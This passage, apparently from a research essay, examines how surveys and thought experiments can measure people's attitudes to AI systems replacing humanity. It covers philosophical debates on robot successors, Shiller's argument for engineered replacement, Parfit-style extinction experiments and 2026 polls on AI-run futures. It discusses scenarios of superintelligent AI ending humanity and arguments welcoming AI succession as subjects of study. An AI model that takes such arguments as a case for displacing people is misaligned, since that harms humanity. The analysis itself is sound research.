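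Respondents can still use a technicality to avoid making the judgement if the question allows one. In 2009, Scott Alexander described asking friends whether a doctor should kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save ten dying patients. One friend gave a correct biological reason why the transplants would not work. Alexander then asked what the friend would do in "the least convenient possible world", where everyone's tissues were compatible and the objection failed. The friend mumbled something about counterfactuals and refused to answer.

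Alexander's rule is to imagine a world where your favourite excuse is false, and answer the question there. He lets you either reject the whole basis of the argument, or accept it and name the fact that stops it from applying to the real world. Mentioning the awkward fact without taking either position doesn't count. If somebody's only reason for not giving to charity is that corrupt officials would take the money, she should look for a charity they cannot rob, and if she buys a television instead, corruption was not her real reason.

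The inconvenient world is different for each person. If Ruth says that replacement would be bad because machines aren't conscious, the researcher stipulates that they are and asks again. Karl assumes that the successors will be wise and kind, so he should have to judge successors who are as petty and quarrelsome as we are. The lab employee should have to consider a world in which a treaty would have worked.

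One of Alexander's readers suggested accepting the person's answer and asking what would have to change for them to reverse it. This works well when the researcher doesn't know the reasons behind someone's view. Ruth might reply that she would accept successors if they were her own descendants, gradually altered, a condition that none of the seven questions covers.

The drawback of this rule is that each awkward fact the researcher removes makes the hypothetical less like any AI that a company might actually build. If Ruth accepts successors who are conscious, kind, descended from us and chosen by everybody, we learn a lot about what she values but almost nothing about whether she would support a particular project.

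### Replacement compared with what?

Ruth gave question 1 a score of −8 because the alternative was a world of happy humans. If the alternative had been a lifeless Earth, she might have given it 5 without contradicting herself. A philosophical exchange in 2024 shows how much the choice of alternative affects the judgement.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to save them. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus were going to kill everyone anyway, they propose that we build humanoid robots to take over from us. They borrow the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to study her sick daughter so that it can stand in for her after her death. Each robot would learn one person's memories, habits and tastes, though some might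 draw on human experience in general.

These robots would probably not be conscious, so Lavazza and Vilaça concede that they would preserve only part of what is valuable about a human world, but think this is better than preserving nothing. The robots could extend knowledge and treat each other well, and they might restart life from chemicals and help it evolve towards beings who can feel.

Erler's reply in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) is partly about what would happen and what to do about it. He worries that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. He then grants that refusing to plan for the worst might be irresponsible, and turns to how valuable the robots' world would be. He asks us to imagine being offered many extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker. We would acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish a novel,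 but we would be unaware of all of it, and nobody would ever consciously read the novel. Erler thinks few of us would want those years. For the same reason, he doubts that there is much value in a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, all reaching new heights in their fields without anyone being aware of it.

On this point Erler and his opponents are comparing the same two worlds, one with unfeeling robots and one with nobody, so their disagreement seems to be about values, and no climate forecast would resolve it. Evidence about machine consciousness might make the disagreement matter less, since Erler thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they had experiences. He also describes a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but the individuals carry on in a new form, and someone who had that in mind would hardly be judging a replacement.

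In their rejoinder, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) still say that the robots would be worth creating, though not as a way to hasten our extinction. They think we can try to prevent extinction and develop successors at the same time, and they compare the successors to an insurance policy in case prevention fails. People insure against outcomes they don't want, so Lavazza and Vilaça's answer is not evidence that they want AI to replace us.

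Torres came close to doing so. In a footnote to a 2025 article on AI and extinction, Torres objected to the "digital eugenics" that Lavazza and Vilaça's original paper explores. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) protests that the paper assumes extinction is imminent and irreversible, and that Torres elsewhere uses the term for people who want to eliminate biology altogether. He is right that the label doesn't fit under that definition, but the paper also discusses which people and traits the robots should copy, and suggests letting an algorithm choose. A reader could accept the premise about extinction and still find that part alarming.

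Lavazza and Vilaça go further than their premise requires when they suggest that a superintelligent AI that wiped us out might be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it, and it would incorporate much of what humans had been and done. This successor would cause the extinction, so nobody can defend it as making the best of a disaster that was coming anyway. Erler thinks such a system is unlikely to have the qualities they hope for. In the usual stories it is an unconscious tool that pursues a badly chosen goal, for instance by giving everybody cancer to find a cure sooner.

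Nina Panickssery, who often argues against successionism, gives opposite answers to the two comparisons. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. But she rejects choosing a successor because it would be better than us. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder people could take their place, and she feels the same about her species. She does not object to gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps farm llamas until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

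Panickssery also concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans. So she might agree that the AI world in question 1 is as good as the human one, considered impartially, and still desperately not want it. A researcher who asks only "How good is this world?" and one who asks only "Which world do you want?" could draw opposite conclusions about her views, so it is safer to ask both.

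### Dying out and no longer existing

Comparisons with an empty world are also difficult because extinction is both an event and a lasting condition, which Torres calls Going Extinct and Being Extinct. The distinction is like the one between dying and being dead, since people can dread the pain of dying without minding being dead, or dread both. In a 2025 article, Torres uses it to sort three positions on whether it would be bad for a superintelligent AI to end humanity.

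On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. Ines holds a view of this kind, and Torres does too, with some qualifications. On **further-loss views**, the absence of humans is also bad, because of everything that will never happen as a result. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that this loss is so large that the death of the last 1 per cent of humanity matters far more than the death of the other 99 per cent. On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without humans is better than one in which they continue, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to nature. Most people who hold such views still condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction.

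Torres imagines several ways the AI might end humanity. In one, it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years.

| What the AI does | Equivalence | Further loss | Pro-extinctionist (most versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone with drones and engineered germs | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Terrible, and the lost future may be far worse than the deaths | The killing is terrible, but the world afterwards is better |
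| Kills everyone instantly, with no pain or warning | Depends on whether death harms the person who dies | Very bad even if death harms nobody | Wrong because it cuts lives short, but the world afterwards is better |
| Honestly persuades everyone to stop having children | Not bad | Very bad | Very good |

People with all three positions agree that the event in the top row would be terrible, so a question about violent extinction cannot tell them apart. Their answers in the bottom row all differ. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres cites, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Question 1 therefore describes people choosing not to have children. Because nobody is killed, the answer is mostly a judgement of the world they leave behind.

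Even a voluntary ending might be painful. Torres argues that the last generations could suffer in a way that survivors of ordinary disasters do not, because nobody could comfort them by saying that it isn't the end of the world. A respondent who imagines this despair may judge the scenario worse because of it, so question 1 has to state that the last humans are content.

Torres's three positions are also of limited use for studying successionism, because the AI in Torres's discussion of further-loss views has no moral value of its own. Torres chose this deliberately, since some philosophers, such as Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, count as "human" any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. The word "human" then contains an unstated value judgement, as does Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Two people who both say "we must avoid human extinction"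 may therefore disagree about question 1, so a careful questionnaire uses "no living members of *Homo sapiens*" instead.

If the AIs have value, people with further-loss views will disagree depending on which loss concerns them. Conscious and capable AIs could make up for the loss of happiness or of a finished theory of the universe. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler lists intimate friendships, family celebrations and hilarious jokes among the things that would vanish with us, and it is much less clear that a machine's version of these would be the same.

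### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and that make better use of resources, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. His argument does not depend on an impending disaster.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our failings, such as ageing, cruelty and wanting things we can never have. He then adds what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people alive now should make a modest sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even if this changes who is born.

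Shiller supports the principle by pointing to its counterpart about making the future worse, which most people accept. For example, it would be wrong to enrich ourselves through activities that cause serious global warming, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to our choices. If we must not make the future much worse for a small gain, Shiller sees no good reason why we may refuse a small sacrifice that would make it much better. He concludes that our children should be artificial, because the land, energy and effort that sustain humans could sustain creatures with better lives.

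He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would shrink over the generations, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we are obliged to do this, calling it only "the good and decent thing for us to do".

Shiller would presumably give question 1 a score near 0, because the AIs and the humans in it are equally happy. Making the AIs much happier would raise his score. That version would be a useful eighth question, because it would distinguish people who actively want replacement from people like Karl, who merely don't mind it. Shiller allows that we might keep a token number of humans for the sake of diversity. His argument also depends on scarcity, so if the AIs could flourish on planets that humans had no use for, it would give nobody a reason to step aside. The argument isn't specific to humans, and he suggests in a footnote that it is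 about as plausible that we should do away with all animal life on Earth for the same purpose.

Because most people find his conclusion so unwelcome, Shiller invites sceptics to treat the argument as a reason to doubt one of its assumptions, and he suggests three they might reject. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. Shiller finds this objection very reasonable but points out that it "leaves the moral question untouched", and that anyone who relies on it may have to reconsider if the science changes. Alexander makes the same complaint about his friend and the transplants. Sceptics could also say that humans have some irreplaceable value, or that we owe future generations very little.

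Panickssery's objection is slightly different. She can accept that the successors would have wonderful lives and that future generations matter, and still prefer her own kind. Shiller expects this reaction and compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. Panickssery compares it with loving your family, which hardly anyone considers a prejudice. The two could agree on every fact about the AI world, including how happy everyone in it is, and still disagree about whether to choose it.

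### Are these questions too vague to answer?

Vilaça complains that Torres asks readers to "imagine" a superintelligence when they could imagine many different things. If the details of dying out matter as much as Torres believes, a reader who has few details cannot say much about how bad it would be. Respondents could make the same complaint about question 1, since "conscious and happy" might describe a society of poets or ten billion machines in a contented stupor. Some opponents of successionism add that nobody can list everything they value about human life, so a successor with every feature on the list could still lack something they value.

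Adding more detail only partly solves this problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show that when researchers change one fact in a hypothetical, respondents often change their beliefs about other facts too. For example, telling people that a country is a democracy also changes where in the world they think it is. In our series, someone who reads in question 3 that the AIs feel nothing may picture them as ruthless, even though she is told that they behave just as before. Her lower score would then reflect the ruthlessness she imagined. Dafoe and colleagues found that spelling out the background helps with the details the researcher specifies and with closely related beliefs, but other beliefs still differ between people given different versions.

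This is a serious problem for reporting that consciousness is worth exactly nine points to Karl, but it matters less for distinguishing his view from Ruth's. The researcher can fill in the missing details in several ways, making the AIs poets in one version and contented drones in another, and see whether the answers change. If Ruth gives −8 every time, she was not judging those details. If Karl's score swings from 3 to −9, he cares what the AIs do with their lives, perhaps without having realised it. Respondents can also answer "It depends", provided the researcher then asks what it depends on.

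Researchers can also ask people afterwards what they had assumed, or give the crucial feature an accidental cause. Dafoe and colleagues found that an accidental cause can reduce the imbalance across all background beliefs. In Question 3, for example, researchers might explain that engineers tossed a coin to choose between two equally good chip designs, and that only the rejected design would have produced conscious machines. The respondent would then have no reason to think that the unfeeling AIs came from crueller makers or a more reckless society. But an accidental cause brings its own complications. Here, the respondent has to believe that a civilisation left machine consciousness to a coin toss, and she may decide that such careless people deserved to be replaced.

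## Experiments on how bad people judge human extinction to be

Ruth, Karl and Ines and their scores are fictional, but psychologists have asked several thousand real people how bad it would be for humanity to die out, varying the question to see which details change the answer. None of these experiments included an AI successor, but they show that people's answers depend partly on what they expect would have happened if humanity had survived. Answers to any question about AI replacing humans will also depend partly on this expectation.

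### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody would rank these from best to worst in that order, but people can disagree about which difference is larger. Parfit guessed that most would choose the difference between peace and 99 per cent dead. He himself thought the difference between 99 per cent dead and everyone dead was "very much greater". His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so what has happened so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history.

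The last step adds few deaths, so anyone who finds it larger must think that extinction takes away something besides the lives of the people it kills. A little algebra shows how much they must think it takes away. Let D be the badness of killing everyone alive, and F the further badness of having nobody afterwards. If badness rises in proportion to the number of deaths, and the survivors of the smaller war eventually recover, the two steps are:

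Peace to 99 per cent dead = 0.99D

99 per cent dead to everyone dead = 0.01D + F

The last step is larger only if F is more than 0.98D, which means the person thinks losing the future is about as bad as killing everybody alive, or worse. Ines believes that people who never exist are not harmed, so her F is zero and she would choose the step from peace. Ruth and Karl both think an empty Earth would be a disaster, and could easily choose the last step.

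Parfit's comparison can therefore distinguish Ines from the other two, but it can't distinguish Ruth from Karl because it doesn't show what F consists of. Parfit describes two groups who would share his view for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and would mourn the lost achievements in science, the arts and the struggle for a just world. Happy AIs might satisfy the utilitarians, and AIs that did brilliant science might satisfy some of the others, whether or not those AIs were happy, but Ruth would want neither kind of AI.

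### Testing Parfit's guess

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) were the first to test Parfit's guess about what most people think, by putting a version of his comparison to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. Their main experiment tested whether people find it *uniquely* bad, much worse even than a catastrophe that kills most of humanity.

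Schubert and colleagues randomly divided 1,251 British people into five groups. The control group read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They dropped the word "peace" because it has pleasant associations, and "nuclear war" because the cause didn't matter. They replaced 99 per cent with 80 to make recovery more plausible. This also makes it easier for a participant to count as finding extinction uniquely bad, since F now has to exceed only 0.6D.

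Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference in badness was greater. The other four groups did the same with altered descriptions:

- **Zebras:** the catastrophes kill 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophes leave 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children, but kill nobody.
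- **Long-term prompt:** the catastrophes are the same as in the control group, but the text asks people to remember the long-term consequences. It points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future.
- **Utopia:** if humanity survives, it lives for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression.

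Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited these people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

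| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Long-term prompt | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

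Parfit was right about how the public judges extinction. Schubert and colleagues think that people feel so strongly for the victims that they focus on the immediate deaths, and by that measure a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people already does most of the harm possible. This would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when humanity was sterilised and nobody died. Sterilisation reduces D without changing F, so people could change their answer without valuing the future any more than the control group did.

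The American sterilisation result was weaker. The share rose from 19 to 29 per cent, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The effect is in the same direction as the British one and may well be real, but the uncertainty is a reason for caution about scenarios like question 1 in the previous section, where people have no more children. Such scenarios are based on the assumption that if nobody is killed, respondents will mostly judge the world that people leave behind. The experiment used a harsher version of the idea, because involuntary sterility still harms the living. People who want children cannot have them, and the last generation grows old with nobody younger to look after it.

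The long-term prompt more than doubled the British share, although it told people little that they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Perhaps most of the control group had not thought about the future at all, or perhaps participants took the prompt as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. Schubert (2019) concludes in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the experiments, that the public's views on extinction "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about the subject.

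In both the British and the American samples, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that deliberation might lead more people to this view, but they call for more research. People who do well on such puzzles may also differ from others in many ways besides how long they deliberate.

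The people devoted to reducing existential risk mostly found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that the task measures something that affects what people do with their lives. That is plausible, but only 28 people in the control group answered the main question, and many of them had probably seen the question before. According to *Derek Parfit*, an entry in an effective altruism forum's reference pages, his argument motivated many in the movement to work on extinction risk, so some participants may have been repeating a conclusion they already knew.

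All these percentages leave out participants who did not give the expected ranking, who made up 44 of the 257 people in the British control group and 34 of the 99 in the Oxford control group. Some may have thought that a few traumatised survivors would be worse than no survivors, or that extinction would be a good thing. Asking them which of two steps down was larger would have made little sense. But as a result, anyone who preferred a world without humans never reached the main question, and we would most like to know those people's reasons.

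### The forecast inside a valuation

The utopia version described what the future would be like, without asking participants to care more about future people. In Britain, 77 per cent of those who read it found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 50 per cent of those given the long-term prompt. A person's F therefore depends both on what she thinks is worth having and on how much of it she expects humanity would have if it did not go extinct.

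The 183 Americans in the preliminary study showed the same connection without being told anything about the future. On average, they expected the future to be about as good as the present. The better they expected it to be, the worse they judged extinction (r = 0.51). This correlation doesn't establish that the forecast caused the judgement, since people who are fond of humanity may well both expect a better future and judge extinction to be worse. The utopia experiment is better evidence of causation because Schubert and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random.

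Nadia and Owen, who counted AI displacement as a loss of 100 and a loss of 2, may therefore disagree about humanity's future without displacement rather than about values. Nadia may expect humans to abolish poverty and spend a million years making music, while Owen expects another century of wars followed by a nuclear one. If Owen came to share her optimism, he might also put the loss at 100. Multiplying probability by badness to get an expected loss separates the forecast of whether displacement will happen from the judgement of how bad it would be, but that judgement still depends on a forecast of what would happen otherwise.

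The same could be true of people who say they would not mind AI replacing humanity. Some may think machines are as good as humans, while others may have entirely human-centred values but believe we will ruin the planet anyway. A question that describes only the AI world cannot distinguish these groups, so the questions in the previous section also described ten billion happy humans. Researchers could also ask respondents how well they expect humans to do, then check whether the pessimists are the ones who say they would not mind.

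The utopia version's description of extinction adds that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which is missing from the control version. Some of the increase may have come from this loss rather than from the happy future. The distinction matters a great deal for AI, because machines might preserve human knowledge and culture. Participants in the control group could imagine that something would preserve them, but the utopia version ruled this out.

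### Asking about badness and likelihood separately

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the same people whether human extinction would be bad and how likely it was. In the 2024 survey, for example, participants said whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". They then estimated how likely this was.

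| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good | Median likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% | 5% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% | 15% |
| US, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% | 5% |

Coleman and colleagues had expected participants in China to give lower likelihoods, on the theory that people in more collectivist societies worry less about technology. The Chinese median was higher, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.10). Judgements of badness were very similar in the two countries. All participants came from online panels, so neither set of figures is a reliable estimate for a whole country.

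About a quarter of the Americans said that extinction would be neither good nor bad, but many of them may not have meant it. In the 2024 survey, participants also rated how bad extinction would be from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). About 185 of the 251 gave a rating above the midpoint, although only about 166 had called extinction bad. The three-way question alone would therefore have misclassified at least about 19 people, who answered "neither" or "good" but rated extinction 5 or higher for badness on the next question.

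Coleman and colleagues also asked people what they had imagined. Most had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, though they were split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad, so suffering was not their only objection. Among the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. AI systems that continued human science would address part of the objection about progress. Whether they would also fulfil the duty to future generations depends on whether AI systems count as a future generation.

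Participants answered both questions, and Coleman and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could check whether the people who called extinction good also expected it. The medians alone can't show whether the two answers went together. If hardly anyone both expected and welcomed extinction, that would count against the idea that people come to terms with a disaster by deciding they like it, at least for extinction in general.

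### Why priorities are a poor guide to values

We might expect someone who thinks extinction would be terrible, and has a 5 per cent chance of happening this century, to make preventing it a very high priority. Whether people seem to do so depends on how researchers ask. In the 2022 American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In 2024, another American sample ranked extinction sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

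To find out why, Coleman and colleagues asked participants for a **required likelihood**, the lowest probability of extinction this century that would make preventing it the top priority. The median was 30 per cent in the US and 40 per cent in China. In the US, 71 per cent of people gave a required likelihood higher than their own estimate of the probability of extinction, which implies that they did not think extinction likely enough for preventing it to be the top priority. Yet 63 per cent of the same sample had agreed that it should be. These two figures add up to 134 per cent, so at least a third of the participants must have given both answers.

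The measure could still be useful for studying attitudes to AI. If a researcher asked how likely displacement would have to be before governments made preventing it their top priority, Ruth might say 10 per cent, and Karl would say that no probability was high enough. A refusal like Karl's would be informative even if the exact percentages were not. An experiment with 1,000 Americans showed that the percentages are not stable.

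Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. Then everyone answered the same question about human extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median required likelihood for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, presumably because people noticed how much worse extinction would be. But their answers were still far from proportional to the number of deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so on that basis even someone who would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain should give extinction top priority at a probability of 1 in 8,000.

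Participants then compared the priority of preventing extinction with that of five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to 3 (strongly prioritise extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the group that had considered the city, a difference that could be due to chance. Halving the required likelihood did not detectably change participants' priorities.

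Coleman and colleagues next tried teaching people to reason about expected value. In a new group of 568 Americans, some took a 10-to-15-minute course with exercises such as deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. They learned to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences, and 85 per cent got at least two of the three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method on human extinction. The trained participants' average priority score was −0.69, compared with −0.68 for people without the training.

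The training did have one effect that nobody had predicted. It lowered the median estimate of how likely extinction was, from 12 per cent in the untrained group to 5 per cent in the trained group. Yet the trained group gave extinction the same priority as the untrained group, even though it had just practised multiplying likelihood by consequences.

This means we can't identify successionists like Karl just by looking for people whose priorities don't respond to their forecasts. Karl's vote doesn't depend on his forecast, but most people in these surveys think extinction is bad, and their priorities don't seem to respond to their forecasts either. If a campaigner shows somebody alarming evidence about AI and she is unmoved, she may share Karl's view, or she may think extinction is bad, like most survey respondents.

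Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but they don't regard this as established. Participants may have struggled to apply what they had learned from volcanoes to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. They may also care more about people who are suffering now, or doubt that society can do much about extinction. In the 2022 survey, 92 per cent said some actions would reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction might not seem worth much money.

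The experiments also do not prove that valuations have no effect on priorities. The city question was meant to make extinction seem worse, but the researchers did not ask participants afterwards how bad extinction would be. The question may therefore have changed only people's thresholds. A stronger test would be to describe the utopia that Schubert and colleagues used, confirm that the description made extinction seem worse, and then ask about priorities.

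Small differences in presentation may matter more than either intervention did. The control groups in the two experiments used the same scale, yet one leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (0.54) and the other towards the everyday issues (−0.68). The first group had just read about a risk that would certainly kill the world's entire population, and its priority question, unlike the second group's, stated that everyone would be killed. The comparison was unplanned and the samples differed, but the gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question.

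### What would change with an AI successor

None of these surveys could have identified Karl's view. The wording that Coleman and colleagues used in 2024 specifies that no humans will ever live again, but not who or what else exists. Karl would answer "bad" if he pictured an empty planet and "neither" if he pictured a civilisation of wise machines. In their two 2023 experiments, AI appears only in a list of possible causes of extinction, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics.

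An answer of "good" or "neither" is therefore not evidence of successionism. Across the three samples in the table, about 42 people said that extinction would be good. Some may have been thinking of the animals that humans kill, or of an end to human suffering, and would be dismayed if machines replaced humans. Ines, who does not care whether there are any AIs, would naturally answer "neither". The two-thirds who said "bad" may include people who would change their minds if they heard that humans would have successors.

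Even people who think a lot about extinction can disagree about whether it matters to the question that AI succeeds humans. In *Discussion Thread*, part of a debate week on an effective altruism forum, participants voted on a statement about extinction. A footnote implied that if AI took over and biological humans died out, this would not count as extinction so long as the AI continued to exist. One voter objected that this completely changed the meaning of the statement and ignored the footnote when voting, so two people could have cast the same vote about opposite outcomes. An organiser replied that the footnote might need editing so that such a world would be exempt only if it contained morally valuable digital minds.

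No later experiment seems to have added a successor to Parfit's comparison. The nearest evidence is a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They asked people to compare two histories, one with a million people alive at a time for 300,000 years and the other with a billion alive at a time for 300 years. Participants preferred the longer history, although the total number of people and amount of happiness were the same in both. The researchers conclude that people want humanity to continue for its own sake, and not just because more people could then be happy.

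If that is right, a world of AIs as happy as we would have been might not console them. But participants may have had other reasons for their choice. An ending in 300 years feels much closer than one in 300,000, and it would involve a billion people at once. The result also doesn't show whether they would have accepted machines as a continuation of humanity. Someone who wants humanity to last 300,000 years might count our AI descendants as part of it, or might think that humanity had ended.

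A researcher could find out by running the comparison twice. In one version, the last outcome is a catastrophe that kills everyone and leaves the Earth empty. In the other, the same catastrophe kills everyone, but conscious and happy AI systems survive and build a civilisation as good as the one humans would have had. Both versions would tell participants that humanity has a long and happy future if it survives, so that people who expect a bleak future are not mistaken for people who don't mind extinction. If S is the value a person places on the AI civilisation, the last step is 0.2D + F in the first version and 0.2D + F − S in the second. Ruth would probably find the last step larger in both versions, because S is close to zero for her. Ines would find it smaller in both. Karl would find it larger when the Earth was empty and smaller when the AIs inherited it.

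## Polls about an AI-run future and the survey nobody has run

Psychologists have not yet included AI successors in their questions about extinction, but pollsters have started asking Americans how they would feel about living under AI. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults, selected to represent the country, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo published the main results on her blog on 28 November. The table uses her summaries of the questions.

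| Subject of the question | Result | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-run future | 67% view it negatively | Valuation |
| A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure | Valuation |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it | Personal preference |
| Who should make major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them | Personal preference |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist | Personal preference |
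| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them | Policy |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it | Policy |

People could give their opinion of an AI-run future without deciding whether it was coming, so none of these results is a forecast. Ruth would be among the 67 per cent, although she does not expect such a future. The figures don't show how many others dislike an AI-run future without expecting it.

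Teslo calls the result "a rejection of AI gone right", since nobody dies in these futures. But respondents may not have believed that AI had gone right. She thinks most people sense that such a future would slowly take away the power they now have through their work and their place in institutions. If so, some of the 67 per cent were judging what they expected an AI-run world to become. Researchers could ask a follow-up question stipulating that life under AI stays comfortable for a thousand years, and count how many of them still object.

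The poll asked about living in a world run by AI, so it is evidence about attitudes to disempowerment, not extinction. Someone might hate living under AI but be content for machines to inherit the Earth after humans had died out peacefully. Some of the 41 per cent who did not reject life under superintelligent AI were probably unsure rather than in favour. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of the sample (59 minus 45) rejected a world run by superintelligent AI but did not say such systems should never exist.

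In an earlier survey, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans what they would want in a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they would want the gains shared broadly and equally. He notes that such a world may never arrive, but that doesn't matter for a conditional question. Perhaps some of the 65 per cent who in November rejected a world without work were picturing a few companies owning all the robots. A question that specified who owns the robots would help show whether people object to losing work or losing income.

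### Harmful if it comes, but will it come?

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, strongly criticised another Blue Rose survey on AI in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It says Blue Rose gave the most prominence to the finding that 69 per cent of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful", and little to a more balanced finding, that 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 per cent pessimistic. ITIF dismisses the first finding as a science-fiction hypothetical and says the second reflects actual public sentiment.

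The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Ruth would say that superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, but she could still be optimistic about AI because she doesn't expect anyone to build a superintelligent one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13 per cent of them must have given both answers, since 69 and 44 add up to 113. Knowing the exact share would be more useful than arguing about which figure belongs in the headline.

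ITIF has a stronger objection to a political advertisement that Blue Rose tested on respondents. In the script, AI "is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years, a forecast that ITIF says has no credible basis. Hearing such a forecast may make people more hostile to AI without changing their values.

### What "concerned" leaves out

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all.

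As in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, ratings of concern combine a forecast with a value judgement. We learn a little about both from the 73 per cent who were concerned, but the 25 per cent who were not could have either Ruth's reason or Karl's.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That reading is reasonable, but it is a weak claim about their forecasts because the question is about something that "could potentially" happen. A person who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance might well be very concerned.

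We also don't know that the 73 per cent were thinking of displacement. When asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Many may have imagined a war or an engineered plague, which would not leave AI in charge.

### How wording changes the answers

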